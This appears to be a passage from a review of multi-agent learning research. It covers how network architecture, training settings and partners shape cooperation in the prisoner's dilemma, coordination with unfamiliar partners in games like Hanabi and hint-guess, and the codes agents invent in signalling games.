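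When two extorting agents trained together, cooperation rose within each game as each adapted to the other. The weight updates then reinforced it from one game to the next. The researchers attribute the A2C agents' relapses to unstable training. They ran the staged A2C tests from only five random starting points, compared with ten for the predictive agents, so the frequency of such relapses is uncertain. The difference in stability may arise because the predictive agents retrained on all the games collected so far, while A2C learns from recent games and can lose a behaviour it has stopped practising.

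The A2C agents reached cooperation in the mixed pool. The fixed strategies may have helped keep it stable, because an agent that stopped adapting within the game would have lost reward against them.

The agents learned to behave differently with different co-players. Partway through training in the mixed pool, both kinds of agent began a game by trying to extort the co-player, and cooperation between learners increased as the game went on. When an agent recognized a fixed strategy that did not reciprocate as tit-for-tat does, it mostly defected. The same agents would therefore look more cooperative in a test that used only games between learners than in one that used only games against the fixed strategies.

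The last two rows of the table show that the same GRU can end in mutual defection. Without the fixed strategies, the agents had little reason to learn to adapt within a game. When they received the fixed strategies' probabilities at the start, along with a marker for other learners, they did not need to infer anything from play. Both cases lacked the pressure that had made extortion profitable. In the test without fixed strategies, the researchers also replaced the predictive agents' pretraining games with random moves, but the A2C agents, which had no such pretraining, defected as well.

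The experiments by Weis and colleagues show that a network with memory can reach cooperation by this route, and that its partners and inputs determine whether it does. They did not compare the GRU with any other architecture, so the results do not show that recurrence is better for this than attention. The results also do not show how much memory the agents need. Clearing the hidden state every few rounds would be a good test of memory's role, because the weights, inputs and partners could all stay the same. If adaptation within the game causes the cooperation, agents whose hidden state is cleared after every round should defect even in the mixed pool. The question of memory length is different for language-model agents, which can reread the history as text.

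### Recognizing individual co-players

The GRU agents started each game without knowing who the co-player was. In a population where the same agents meet repeatedly, an agent could recognize its opponents and treat them differently. Morozov and Feigel (2026), in *Emergence of cooperation due to opponent-specific responses in Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that this can produce high levels of cooperation without family ties, spatial structure or explicit reciprocity. It requires only that an agent's willingness to cooperate varies with the opponent, for example with its appearance or behaviour patterns, and that the agent recognizes opponents consistently over several encounters.

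In Nautilus' *Does Cooperation Beat Cheating After All?* (2026), Morozov recalls that the work began with small populations of neural networks, built by Feigel, that always became cooperative when they evolved. Neither knew why, so they developed simpler models to explain it. The payoffs Morozov gives are 10 each for mutual cooperation, 20 and −10 when one player defects, and 0 for mutual defection, ten times those used here. In a conventional model, where each agent is equally likely to cooperate with every partner, the population collapses into defection within about 500 generations.

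A player's response to each opponent need not depend on what that opponent does. In Rutgers University's *A Rutgers-led study offers a hopeful twist*, Morozov says it is enough to remember an opponent and "react in the same way" each time. Tit-for-tat, by contrast, reacts to the last move, so it would treat two strangers identically if they had made the same move.

A small example shows how selection can favour this. Suppose members of group A cooperate with one another and defect against everyone else, while members of group B always defect. If A makes up a share *f* of the population and agents meet at random, members of A earn *f* per encounter on average and members of B earn 0, so A grows from any starting size. If members of A could not tell the groups apart and cooperated with everybody, members of B would earn 1 more than members of A in every encounter, and A would shrink.

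In the same example, a defector that looks like a member of A earns 2*f*, twice as much as a true member, and spreads until others learn to tell the two apart. Morozov notes that agents might hide or blur their recognizable features, but leaves this to future research.

Even without deception, the cooperative populations do not last forever. Morozov describes groups that multiply quickly because many others cooperate with them. If the members of such a group do not cooperate with one another, the population collapses once they dominate it. If they do, cooperation holds until a new mutant outcompetes them, and a chaotic transition follows. AlphaGalileo's *Cooperation Beats Selfishness More Often Than Scientists Thought* reports that populations repeatedly evolved towards high cooperation across thousands of simulations. But it also describes two populations followed for 2,000 generations.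 One became almost entirely cooperative and the other collapsed into defection, so recognition evidently makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it.

These results seem to conflict with those of Weis and colleagues, whose agents defected once they knew what kind of co-player they faced. The difference probably lies in what the information revealed and in how the agents changed. The marker in that experiment identified a co-player as a learner but did not show whether it cooperated or defected. Each learner also adjusted its weights to raise its own reward, which favours defecting against a partner whose response is fixed. In an evolving population, by contrast, groups whose members cooperate with one another can outgrow groups that do not.

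Morozov and Feigel's explanation does not depend on any particular kind of network, since their simpler mathematical models also produce cooperation. Architecture could still matter by making individuals easier or harder to recognize, especially when they look alike, because a network can then tell them apart only from a record of their past moves.

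## Attention and coordination with unfamiliar partners

Two agents that have never met have no record of each other's past moves, so they can coordinate only if they already play in compatible ways. Agents that learned through self-play often do not. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) shows that separately trained pairs in the lever game settle on different levers with equal rewards. Separately trained agents can also learn incompatible signals.

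Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, use a guessing game as an example. Alice sees a pet, equally likely to be a cat or a dog, and Bob must guess which. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses them 10. Alice can signal "on" or "off" without penalty, or show Bob the pet for a penalty of 3. Either player can also end the game for a reward of 1.

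Pairs that train together learn one of two codes, with "on" meaning either cat or dog, and score 10 with either. If both codes are equally common, agents from different pairs share a code only half the time and score 0 on average. Showing the pet would score 7 with any sensible partner, but pairs trained in self-play have no reason to do this because a code scores 10.

Cross-play exposes such private conventions. Researchers train several pairs from different seeds, then match the first player from each run with the second player from every run and enter the scores in a grid. The diagonal holds the self-play scores, and the average of the other cells is the cross-play score. The pattern in the grid matters as well as the average. In the pet game, the average is 0 because the agents fall into two groups, and each agent understands its own group perfectly but misreads everyone in the other.

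Hu and colleagues introduced this test in Hanabi. They trained 12 agents with simplified action decoding, using three seeds for each of four variants of an LSTM network. The agents scored only 2.52 in cross-play, which reflects differences in both seed and architecture. When the team added Other-Play, agents with the simplest network cooperated almost perfectly with each other, while those with more layers or shortcut connections were less compatible. Extra capacity may allow agents to develop more conventions, but three seeds per variant are too few to be sure.

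The same team asked 20 members of a board game club to play with two of the agents. They averaged 15.75 points with an Other-Play agent and 9.15 with a self-play agent. That self-play agent had averaged 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in random seed, so an agent can play well with near-copies of itself and still do much worse with people.

Self-play doesn't always lead to private conventions. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), driving agents from five separate training runs did about as well with each other as with their own training partners. This may be because driving leaves fewer choices for partners to settle between themselves than a card game does.

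### The hint-guess game

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Intuitive Policies Using Action Features*, tested whether architecture affects which conventions agents learn. They kept the game and the learning algorithm (Q-learning in self-play) the same and changed only the network.

In their game, a hinter and a guesser each hold five cards that both can see. Each card has a number from 1 to 3 and a letter from A to C. Only the hinter knows which of the guesser's cards is the target. The hinter shows one of its own cards, the guesser picks one of its own, and both earn 1 if the pick has the target's number and letter. Guessing at random scores about 0.28 on average, rather than 0.2, because a hand can contain duplicates of the target.

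People would usually show a card that resembles the target, but some hands require more thought. Suppose the hinter holds 1B and 3C, the guesser holds 1B and 2A, and the target is 2A. Neither of the hinter's cards resembles the target, but showing 1B would point to the guesser's own 1B, so a sensible hinter shows 3C and a sensible guesser infers that the target is 2A.

The researchers trained 20 pairs with each of five architectures. The hinter and guesser had separate weights, and the order of the cards changed at random so that pairs could not use position as a code. In the formulas below, *Q* is the estimated reward of an action, *O*₁ to *O*ₙ are the cards an agent observes, and *A*ₖ is the card that action *k* would play. FF is a feedforward network. SA is self-attention, in which each input item can draw on every other. CA is cross-attention, in which the playable cards supply the queries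 and the observed cards supply the keys and values.

| Architecture | Formula | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | *Q* = FF(*O*₁, …, *O*ₙ) | 0.85 | 0.27 |
| Feedforward, action as input | *Q*ₖ = FF(*O*₁, …, *O*ₙ, *A*ₖ) | 0.87 | 0.28 |
| Self-attention | *Q* = FF(Mean(SA(*O*₁, …, *O*ₙ))) | 0.87 | 0.27 |
| Cross-attention, actions as input | *Q* = FF(Mean(CA(*A*₁, …, *A*ₘ, *O*₁, …, *O*ₙ))) | 0.85 | 0.29 |
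| Self-attention, action as input | *Q*ₖ = FF(Mean(SA(*O*₁, …, *O*ₙ, *A*ₖ))) | 0.76 | 0.37 |
| – pairs that hint by similarity | same | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| – pairs that hint by dissimilarity | same | 0.72 | 0.71 |

With four of the architectures, agents did well with their own partners but no better than chance with other agents' partners. An earlier version of the paper, *Learning to Coordinate with Humans using Action Features* (2022), also tested an LSTM, which scored 0.30 in cross-play.

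The 0.37 for self-attention with actions as input, which looks like a slight improvement, is an average over pairings that almost all scored either far higher or far lower. The runs split into two groups, one in which the hinter shows the card most like the target and one in which it shows the card least like it. Agents coordinated almost as well with strangers from their own group as with their training partners. With agents from the other group, they scored close to zero, well below chance, because each group read the other's hints backwards. If the runs split evenly, a quarter of pairings fall within each group and half are mixed, which gives 0.25 × 0.77 + 0.25 × 0.71 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.37.

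The architecture thus reduced a huge number of possible codes to two. A network that can compare any two cards still has to learn whether a resemblance counts for or against a card, and the pair can earn reward either way as long as both partners agree. Similarity earns somewhat more reward, probably because it is more precise, since only one kind of card is identical to a given hint while four of the nine kinds have nothing in common with it. But if only the hinter switched to similarity, a partner that had learned the opposite would misinterpret the hints, so a pair can remain stuck with the worse convention.

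Agents in the similarity group also handled the harder hands as a person would. In the example with 3C, they made the sensible choice every time, although they had never trained on human data. Ma and colleagues had ten university students give hints in 15 games each, without feedback, and passed the hints to other students and to the agents. Human guessers scored 0.75 and the similarity agents scored 0.77, while the plain feedforward agents scored barely above chance. The similarity agents picked the same card as the human guesser in 80.7% of games, compared with 40.7% for the feedforward agents.

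However, the human test used only agents from the similarity group. An agent from the other group would presumably have misread most of the students' hints. Someone who trained a single pair with this architecture would have a roughly even chance of getting one that works with people, and would need to know something about people to tell whether it would.

### Which part of the design helped

Neither attention nor a description of each action improved cross-play by itself. Ma and colleagues suggest that the successful design worked because it processed actions and observations with the same weights. If the same calculation encodes the 2B on the table and the 2B the agent could play, their resemblance is easy to detect. In the plain feedforward network, "play 2B" is one of several outputs, with no built-in connection to the 2B in the input. Cross-attention receives both cards but encodes them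 with different weights, so the network must learn that they match.

This explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate it. The cross-attention network also lacked the non-linear layers that followed attention in the successful network, and either difference could have hurt its performance. A cleaner test would add those layers to the cross-attention network and make it use the same weights for both kinds of card. Shared weights are also worth trying in a network without attention.

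The advantage also depended on the game. With three cards per hand, the two groups appeared again, with cross-play scores of 0.81 and 0.80, but the self-attention design averaged 0.43 overall, slightly below the plain feedforward network's 0.47. In a simpler version where both players held the same three cards, the self-attention design averaged 0.45 in cross-play, even though its similarity group scored a perfect 1.00. The feedforward network averaged 0.87, so an untested feedforward agent would have been the better choice for playing that game with strangers.

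The way the input represented the cards mattered as much as the network. In another version, hands had three cards, each with a single number from 0 to 19. The researchers first used one-hot encoding, which represents each number as a list of nineteen 0s and one 1. This makes any two different numbers equally dissimilar, so the encoding does not show that 4 is closer to 5 than to 15. Cross-play scores fell to 0.36, about the same as random guessing, and no groups formed.

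The alternative was sinusoidal encoding, which represents a number *n* by the values sin(*ωn*) and cos(*ωn*) for many frequencies *ω*. The dot product of the encodings of *n* and *m* is a sum of terms cos(*ω*(*n* − *m*)), which depends only on how far apart the numbers are. With the same architecture and these inputs, the agents again formed two groups, with cross-play scores of 0.92 within one group and 0.93 within the other.

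Agents in the similarity group put both hands in order and matched them by position. If the hinter held 1, 2 and 3 and the guesser held 2, 3 and 4, they used 1 to hint at 2, 2 for 3 and 3 for 4. Matching the closest numbers would have left no hint for the 4. The other group reversed one of the hands, using 1 for 4 and 3 for 2. When the hands had no duplicates, both groups followed their rule 99.9% of the time.

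A larger attention module may have affected which convention the agents chose. The overall cross-play score was 0.76 with three layers and four attention heads (sets of attention weights that work in parallel), compared with 0.52 with one layer and one head. Scores within the groups barely changed, so the larger network probably had more of its pairs in the same group, though with only 20 pairs that could be chance.

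Other-Play and off-belief learning, two training methods designed for coordinating with unfamiliar partners, scored only 0.35 and about 0.28 in the original five-card game. Off-belief learning discourages agents from reading meaning into free signals, but hint-guess requires them to do so. In this game, then, changing the architecture and inputs enabled coordination that these better-known training methods did not.

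### Training settings and shared knowledge

Results from Hanabi suggest the opposite. Forkel and colleagues used entropy regularization, which rewards agents during training for keeping their choices somewhat random. This randomness makes it harder for partners to establish a private code, because neither follows it reliably. After training, they removed the randomness by making agents always take their most likely action. They proved that if a policy is a table of probabilities, strong enough entropy regularization makes training converge to the same policy from any starting point, and that this policy treats interchangeable options alike.

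In two-player Hanabi, with the same LSTM network, raising the strength of this push from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the cross-play score from 15.45 to 24.45 and lowered the self-play score by only 0.03. The cross-play gain was about three times the largest that Muglich and colleagues got by averaging a network over colour relabellings.

Architecture still affected how well the method worked. Feedforward agents became compatible with each other only when the method was applied much more strongly. Forkel and colleagues suggest this is because these agents remember only their latest observation, so they have to rely on highly specialized conventions to convey information. In five-player games, an LSTM design that handles public and private information separately scored 23.59 in cross-play, compared with 21.27 for the ordinary LSTM at the same setting.

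Too much randomness can also prevent useful coordination. If showing the pet costs 8 instead of 3, Alice can still earn 2 that way with a reliable partner. But while Bob's guesses remain partly random during training, showing the pet earns less on average than ending the game, so Alice learns to end it for 1. In Yokai, a cooperative card game with hidden information, self-play and cross-play scores matched only when the push toward randomness was so strong that the agents could no longer learn to play well.

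Differences between similar architectures may matter very little. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) trained Other-Play agents for Yokai with 22 variations in network type, depth, starting weights and training settings. They kept the 11 that played well enough with their own partners, all of which used a GRU or an LSTM. Agents averaged 4.89 points with partners from the same variation and 4.85 with partners from a different one, well within the margin of error.

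This doesn't contradict the hint-guess results, because the study included no attention networks and the GRU and LSTM are similar. The feedforward agents played too poorly in self-play to reach the final comparison. Excluding weak players makes sense in a test of whether competent agents are compatible, but here it also removed the largest difference in architecture.

Programs written by language models now have the best cross-play scores in Yokai. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) asked models to write players that would work well with independently written partners. The models could test a program only against copies of itself. In the nine-card game with perfect memory, programs by GPT-6 Astra averaged 7.3 in cross-play, compared with 4.8 for the best earlier method. On one layout of the cooking game Overcooked V2, ordinary self-play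 agents scored 145 with their own partners and −81 with strangers, while programs by Claude Fable 5.1 scored 174 with their own partners and 172 with strangers. Programs by models from different companies were also compatible with each other.

Language models have all learned from a great deal of human writing, which may give them similar ideas about what a stranger would expect. This shared knowledge could lead them to the same choice between two equally workable conventions, something the architecture in hint-guess could not do. The instructions may also explain part of the gain, since Chirra and colleagues told the models to prepare for unfamiliar partners, while self-play rewards an agent only for doing well with its own partners.

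### Agents that model their own attention

Another possibility is that attention helps agents coordinate when they can also predict where their own attention will go. Attention schema theory, from neuroscience, holds that the brain keeps a simplified model of its own attention and uses the same mechanisms to follow the attention of others. Liu, Bolotta and colleagues compared five ways of combining an attention module with a GRU that serves as the model of attention in *Attention Schema in Neural Agents* (2023).

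| Design | How the observation reaches the policy |
|---|---|
| Attention only | Through attention, with no GRU |
| Model first | Through the GRU, then attention |
| Attention first | Through attention, then the GRU |
| Independent | Through attention and the GRU in parallel |
| Attention schema | Through attention, while the GRU predicts attention's output and switches individual attention weights on or off |

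In the last design, training penalizes the squared difference between the predicted and actual output of attention. The researchers tested the designs in two cooperative games. In GhostRun, a team loses points for every ghost in any member's view. In MazeCleaners, two agents share a reward for each part of a maze they clean.

The attention schema did best in both games, but the researchers call its advantage "marginal" and the results preliminary. They present the rewards as charts, without a numerical estimate of the effect. The GhostRun comparison used ten seeds. The researchers also tried putting the on-off switches on the actions or on the output of attention, but both worked less well than switching the attention weights.

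Neither game shows whether the agents modelled each other. An agent that tracks ghosts more accurately will help its team even if it ignores its teammates. Liu and colleagues did not study the prediction of other agents' attention, which they left for future work.

Farrell, Ziman and Graziano (2024), in *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*, studied that question with a similar design. They trained networks to sort pictures and recorded each network's attention as it did so. They then scrambled half the records and trained the last layers of other networks to tell real records from scrambled ones, a task where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

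| | Judging network has a schema | Judging network has no schema |
|---|---|---|
| **Judged network has a schema** | 80.9% | 70.6% |
| **Judged network has no schema** | 54.6% | 52.8% |

On average, a schema raised accuracy by 22 percentage points when it was in the network being judged and by 6 when it was in the judging network. The schema therefore helped mainly by making networks easier to judge. Networks with a schema were no better at learning a second picture-sorting task, which is evidence that the extra parts did not simply make them better at everything.

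The on-off switches may account for some of the readability, though. They set many attention weights to zero, and the saved records from networks with a schema included this effect. Scrambling those records could break up an obvious pattern of zeros that the other networks' records never had. Testing a network with the switches but no training in self-prediction would show how much the prediction contributes.

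In a second test, two networks coloured the same picture, each choosing pixels without seeing the other's current choice. The shared reward each turn was 0.5 times the number of newly coloured pixels, divided by the sum of 1 and 1.7 times the number both had chosen. Averaged over training, the reward was 2.04 when both networks had a schema, 1.91 when one did and 1.76 when neither did. The reward was thus 16% higher with two schemas than with none. Because these averages cover all of training, the gap may partly reflect faster learning.

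In mixed pairs, the network without a schema gradually coloured more pixels, while its partner coloured few. Farrell and colleagues take this as a sign that the network with the schema had become easier to predict. But a partner that colours few pixels is easy to avoid even if it is unpredictable, so the pair may just have divided the work unevenly.

No other group seems to have published a replication of the colouring result, successful or not. The two networks in each pair also trained together, so they could have learned habits that only their partner would recognize. Swapping partners between the 15 training runs would show whether a schema also makes an agent predictable to agents it hasn't trained with.

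## Architecture and the languages agents invent

Partners that can send each other messages have less need to be predictable, but they need a shared code. In the hint-guess game, resemblances between cards favored some codes from the outset. Research on emergent communication usually removes that advantage by giving agents symbols that mean nothing at the start of training.

Most of these experiments use signalling games, which the philosopher David Lewis described in 1969. A sender sees an object and sends a message, usually a short string of symbols, to a receiver that does not know which object the sender saw. In a referential game, the receiver has to pick that object out of several candidates. In a reconstruction game, it has to describe the object. Both agents succeed if the receiver is right, so neither can gain by misleading the other. These games therefore show how agents signal,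 but not whether they would be honest with a rival.

As in the pet game, different codes can earn the full reward. Researchers mostly ask whether a code is compositional, that is, whether each part of a message stands for part of its meaning, as in "red square". Agents with such a code can describe combinations they have never seen.

### Scoring a code

The usual score is topographic similarity, which measures the extent to which objects with similar meanings get similar messages. For every pair of objects, researchers count the features that differ and the edits needed to turn one message into the other. The score is the rank correlation between the two counts.

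Suppose a regular code describes four objects, with the first symbol giving the colour and the second giving the shape. Red square is "aa", red circle is "ab", green square is "ba" and green circle is "bb". A second code is the same except that it swaps the messages for the two green objects.

| Pair of objects | Features that differ | Symbols that differ, regular code | Symbols that differ, after the swap |
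|---|---|---|---|
| Red square, red circle | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Red square, green square | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Red square, green circle | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Red circle, green square | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Red circle, green circle | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Green square, green circle | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The regular code scores 1 because its column matches the features exactly. After the swap, the average of each column is still 4/3. Multiplying the two columns' deviations from that average and adding them up gives −2/3, and the squared deviations in each column add up to 4/3. The correlation is therefore −0.5. (Using ranks makes no difference when a column contains only two values.)

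Agents can communicate perfectly with either code, since every object has its own message. There are 24 ways to assign the four messages to the four objects. Eight score 1 and the other 16 score −0.5, so the average is 0. A random code has a one in three chance of a perfect score, so a high score in a very small game is weak evidence that agents tend to invent regular codes.

### Why regular codes need a bias

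The swapped code is less irregular than it looks. Its first symbol still gives the colour, and its second is "a" for the red square and the green circle and "b" for the other two. Someone who treated that distinction as a basic feature would call the swapped code regular and the original irregular.

Kuciński, Kołodziej and colleagues (2021) turn this observation into a general argument in *Catalytic Role Of Noise And Necessity Of Inductive Biases*. If every combination of features is equally common, relabelling the objects leaves their frequencies unchanged, so the data cannot show which set of features a code should follow. They conclude that learning a compositional code requires prior assumptions related to both the data and how the agents learn.

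Those assumptions don't have to come from the architecture. Kuciński and colleagues also proved that noise in the message channel can favour regular codes if the agents get partial credit. Suppose each symbol in the four-object example has a probability *e* of flipping on its way to the receiver. With the regular code, each flip changes one feature, so the receiver gets 2*e* features wrong on average. With the swapped code, flipping only the second symbol changes one feature, flipping only the first changes two, and flipping both changes one. The receiver then gets 3*e*(1 − *e*) + *e*² = 3*e* − 2*e*² features wrong on average. At *e* = 0.1, this is 0.28 for the swapped code and 0.20 for the regular one.

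Partial credit is essential here. The probability that at least one symbol flips is the same for both codes, so rewarding only fully correct answers would favour neither.

The team's experiments used pictures of objects in four shapes and four colours. A convolutional sender described each picture in two symbols, and a feedforward receiver had one output for colour and another for shape. Across 100 seeds, average topographic similarity was 0.79 without noise and peaked at 0.87 with a noise level of 0.1. A random code would average at most 0.2.

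When the researchers doubled the number of filters in the sender's convolutional layers, the peak barely changed, at 0.86. Cutting the pictures into tiles and shuffling them, which makes shapes harder for convolution to recognize, had a much larger effect. Without noise, the receiver's accuracy fell from 97% with intact pictures to 79% with tiles of 16 by 16 pixels and 53% with tiles of 8 by 8. Topographic similarity also fell, but it was much higher among the runs that still reached high accuracy. Convolution may therefore help mainly by letting the sender detect the features.

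The receiver's two outputs mattered most. When the researchers trained these outputs on arbitrary mixtures of colour and shape, the agents' codes became regular in terms of those mixtures rather than colour and shape. So the agents had adopted whatever features the designers built into the outputs and the loss (the measure of error that training reduces). An experimenter who saw only the original result could easily have concluded that the agents had discovered colour and shape by themselves.

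### Attention in the sender and the receiver

Ri, Ueda and Naradowsky (2023), in *Emergent Communication with Attention*, changed the agents' architecture more directly. Each object in their referential game combined two of ten kinds of clothing, such as a T-shirt and a sneaker, giving 45 types. Each picture showed both items at random positions on a black background. The sender described it with two symbols from a vocabulary of 20, and the receiver chose among 15 candidates. Agents trained on 30 of the types and were then tested on the other 15.

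A pretrained convolutional network turned each picture into a 7-by-7 grid of vectors, or lists of numbers. Agents without dynamic attention averaged these into one vector. Agents with dynamic attention kept the whole grid and could focus on different parts of the picture for each symbol. Ri and colleagues built LSTM and Transformer versions of both designs and gave the agents with and without dynamic attention the same number of weights.

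With both LSTMs and Transformers, pairs of agents developed more compositional codes and did better on new combinations when both agents had dynamic attention than when neither did. Giving attention to only one agent helped less reliably, and in the LSTM pairs it did not raise topographic similarity, whether that agent was the sender or the receiver. This makes sense if the receiver has to link each symbol to the same part of the picture as the sender.

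Attention also improved accuracy during training, so the more regular codes could have been a by-product of better learning. To check this, the researchers compared pairs with and without attention that had reached similar training accuracy, about 75%. Every pair with attention in both agents still did significantly better than any pair without it.

This is good evidence that the design mattered, but the agents did not have the same information available, even though their numbers of weights were matched. The two items covered about 9% of the picture, so the average of the 49 vectors mixed them with each other and with a large black background. If that is why the agents without attention did worse, cropping the pictures closely around the items should shrink the gap.

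The reported scores also come from the ten agents that generalized best in each setting. If attention made results vary more between runs, the ten best attention runs could score higher even if the typical one did not. Results for all the runs would show how much this selection matters.

Topographic similarity has a drawback in this game because the symbols in a message have an order and the items in a pair don't. Suppose each item has its own symbol and the sender always names the two items in alphabetical order. Changing "ab" to "bc" takes two edits, as many as changing it to "cd", even though "ab" and "bc" share an item. This regular code would score only about 0.75 across the 45 types. If the sender chose an order at random for each type and then stuck to it, the score would be about 0.62. Part of a difference in score between two designs could therefore come from how consistently the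 agents order their symbols.

The attention weights suggest what some of the symbols meant. In one pair of Transformer agents, some symbols referred to a single kind of item, while others covered similar-looking items, such as several kinds of shoes. A few had no consistent meaning. When the researchers tested a pair with all 45 types as candidates, it succeeded 45.3% of the time overall but only 27.7% of the time when the message contained one of these inconsistent symbols.

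Ri and colleagues chose not to compare the LSTM agents with the Transformer agents, because the two architectures differ in several ways. Their study therefore shows the effect of adding dynamic attention within each architecture, but not which of the two is more likely to produce a compositional code.

### Message length and word order

An architecture can also favour codes that work well but don't resemble human language. In human languages, common words tend to be short. In *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2019) tested whether LSTM agents would develop the same pattern. The sender had to identify one of 1,000 inputs, the most common of which made up 13% of cases and the rarest about 0.013%. Messages could have up to 30 symbols.

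People tend to use shorter words for common things, but the agents gave the most common inputs the longest messages, and nearly all their messages were close to the maximum length. The table gives average lengths, weighted by how often each input or word appears. The agents and the random typist had an alphabet of 40 symbols.

| Code | Average length |
|---|---|
| Shortest possible code | 2.29 |
| Arabic, 1,000 most common words | 3.14 |
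| English, 1,000 most common words | 3.68 |
| LSTM agents with a penalty for length | 7.22 |
| Random typing | 21.30 |
| LSTM agents without a penalty | 29.40 |

To find the cause, the researchers examined untrained networks. Untrained senders produced messages of the same lengths as random typing, so they had no bias toward long ones. For untrained receivers, the researchers measured how far apart the network's hidden states were after different messages. The long messages that trained senders used produced the states that were furthest apart, which makes those messages easier to distinguish. The bias toward length therefore seems to come from the receiver, and nothing pushes the sender toward shorter messages because long ones carry no penalty.

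This is unusually direct evidence of an inductive bias, because it appears before any reward has shaped the receiver. But a small penalty for each extra symbol was enough to shorten the messages for common inputs, although fewer runs learned to communicate successfully. Chaabouni and colleagues left tests of Transformers and convolutional networks to later work, so the experiment does not show whether the bias is specific to recurrent networks.

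The same group did compare two architectures in *Word-order biases in deep-agent emergent communication* (Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2019). They taught LSTM agents small languages for describing paths on a grid. In one language, "left 2 right 1 up 3" means two steps left, one right and three up. Other languages put these phrases in reverse or in another fixed order. The agents did not invent these languages, but how fast they learned each one shows which orders suited them.

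| Agent | Easiest order when describing a path | Easiest order when following a description |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM without attention | Reverse | Reverse |
| LSTM with attention | Forward | Reverse |

The result in the first row probably arises because an LSTM without attention has to compress the whole path into its hidden state before it produces any words. The last part of the path is the most recent, so it is the easiest to describe first. Attention gives the agent direct access to every part of the path, which removes most of this advantage. Agents with attention also learned all the languages much faster, so their preferences were visible mainly early in training.

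Other tendencies did not depend on attention. When describing paths, agents with and without attention both had more trouble with languages that let one phrase interrupt another, as in "I checked the place you recommended out". When each generation of agents with attention learned from the one before, such interruptions became rare.

The researchers also passed down a language in which phrases could come in any order. After ten generations, none of the agents used more than ten of the 120 possible orders for the longest paths. Which orders survived depended heavily on the random seed. The architecture and the process of passing the language down favoured a few orders without determining which ones, much as self-attention in hint-guess led to two opposite conventions.

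### Referring to the past

People often save effort by referring to something they have already mentioned, as in "the same one as before". *It's About Time* (Lipinski, Sobey and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents in a referential game would learn to do this. In the main game, the target had a 25%, 50% or 75% chance of being a repeat from a few rounds earlier.

The researchers tried two ways to encourage references to earlier rounds. One was an additional loss that trained the receiver to predict how long ago the object had last appeared. The other changed how the LSTM received a batch, the group of examples that a network processes together. The standard agents processed a batch of 128 objects as 128 separate sequences of one object each, whereas the modified agents processed it as a single sequence, so the hidden state carried information from each object to the next. A third type of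 agent combined both.

The team counted a run as having developed references to time if the agents used at least one message only when the current object had also appeared a specific number of rounds earlier.

| How the agents processed objects | Runs with references to time, normal loss | Runs with references to time, additional loss |
|---|---|---|
| Separately | 0% | 0% |
| As a sequence | 100% | 100% |
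| Both ways | 98.66% | 97% |

Lipinski and colleagues conclude that changing the loss is not enough for agents to develop temporal references and that the architecture must change. The sequential agents developed these references even when they trained on the ordinary game, where repeats are rare.

However, the change in batching also gave the agents new information. A sender that processes each object separately has no input showing whether the object appeared earlier, so no loss could train it to signal this. The 0% in the first row is therefore not strong evidence that incentives matter little. A fairer test would give the standard agents the previous few objects as input, then compare the two losses again.

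The counting method also favours the sequential agents. A sender that always describes an object the same way can never meet the 100% requirement, because it uses the same message the first time the object appears. An agent whose messages vary with its hidden state could meet it by accident, for example if it uses a message only once and the object happens to be a repeat. Some of the references were clearly real, though. In one run, the sender used the same message for 12 different objects. In a test that showed each object ten times in a row, it used this message every time except the first.

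References to time did not make the agents more accurate or their codes less compositional, although topographic similarity was low for all agents, between 0.1 and 0.2. Early trials with attention-based agents gave results similar to those with LSTMs, which fits the idea that access to earlier objects mattered more than the type of network.

Memory can also make a code less regular. The survey *Deep Learning Agents and the Emergence of Compositional Languages* (Bailey, Child and Weyde, 2026) describes an experiment by Kottur and colleagues (2017) in which one agent answered another's questions about an object, using a single symbol for each answer. The 64 objects covered every combination of four shapes, four styles and four colours.

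When the answering agent had at least 64 symbols, the pair memorized a code for the objects in training and usually failed on new combinations. Limiting the agent to 12 symbols, one for each shape, style and colour, was meant to encourage a regular code. But the agent was recurrent, and it used its hidden state to give a symbol different meanings depending on what it had already said. The agents developed a regular code, and could in most cases describe new combinations, only when the researchers also cleared the hidden state after every exchange.

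### Agents with different networks

Most of these experiments give the sender and receiver similar networks, but agents from different developers may perceive the world through quite different ones. In *Referential communication in heterogeneous communities of pre-trained visual deep networks*, Mahaut, Franzon and colleagues (2023) built communities of agents around image networks that differed in architecture and training. The agents developed a shared code for picking out a target among several candidates, and could use it to some extent for kinds of object they had not seen before. A network from outside the community could also learn the code easily.

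Differences in architecture therefore need not prevent agents from understanding each other. But all these networks had learned to process images before they began to communicate, so they may have categorized objects in similar ways. Mahaut and colleagues found some evidence that the code captured high-level features of objects, which fits this explanation. Repeating the experiment with untrained image networks would show how much the earlier training contributed.

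Mismatched architectures might even make agents' codes more regular. Bailey and colleagues report that Garcia and colleagues (2022) found that such agents had more trouble establishing a working code, but that their codes were more compositional. One possible reason is that similar networks can more easily share quirks that a different network would not pick up.

### Messages that inform nobody

Architecture can also make agents appear to communicate when they do not. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (2019), Lowe, Foerster and colleagues trained agents on simple games with payoff tables and let them send messages. In one case, an agent's messages carried information about its next action but had no effect on the other agent or the game.

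Shared layers can produce this pattern. Agents often compute their action and their message from the same hidden units. If one of these units is positive when the agent is about to cooperate and negative when it is about to defect, an output layer with random weights could send "a" in the first case and "b" in the second. An observer who predicted the agent's moves from its messages might conclude that it honestly announces its intentions, even if its co-player ignores the messages and training never rewarded the agent for being informative.

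Replacing an agent's messages with random ones shows whether its co-player's behaviour depends on them. Giving messages and actions separate layers shows whether a correlation between the two came from shared layers. If the correlation then disappears, it is weak evidence about the agent's disposition, since it came from how the designers connected the network.

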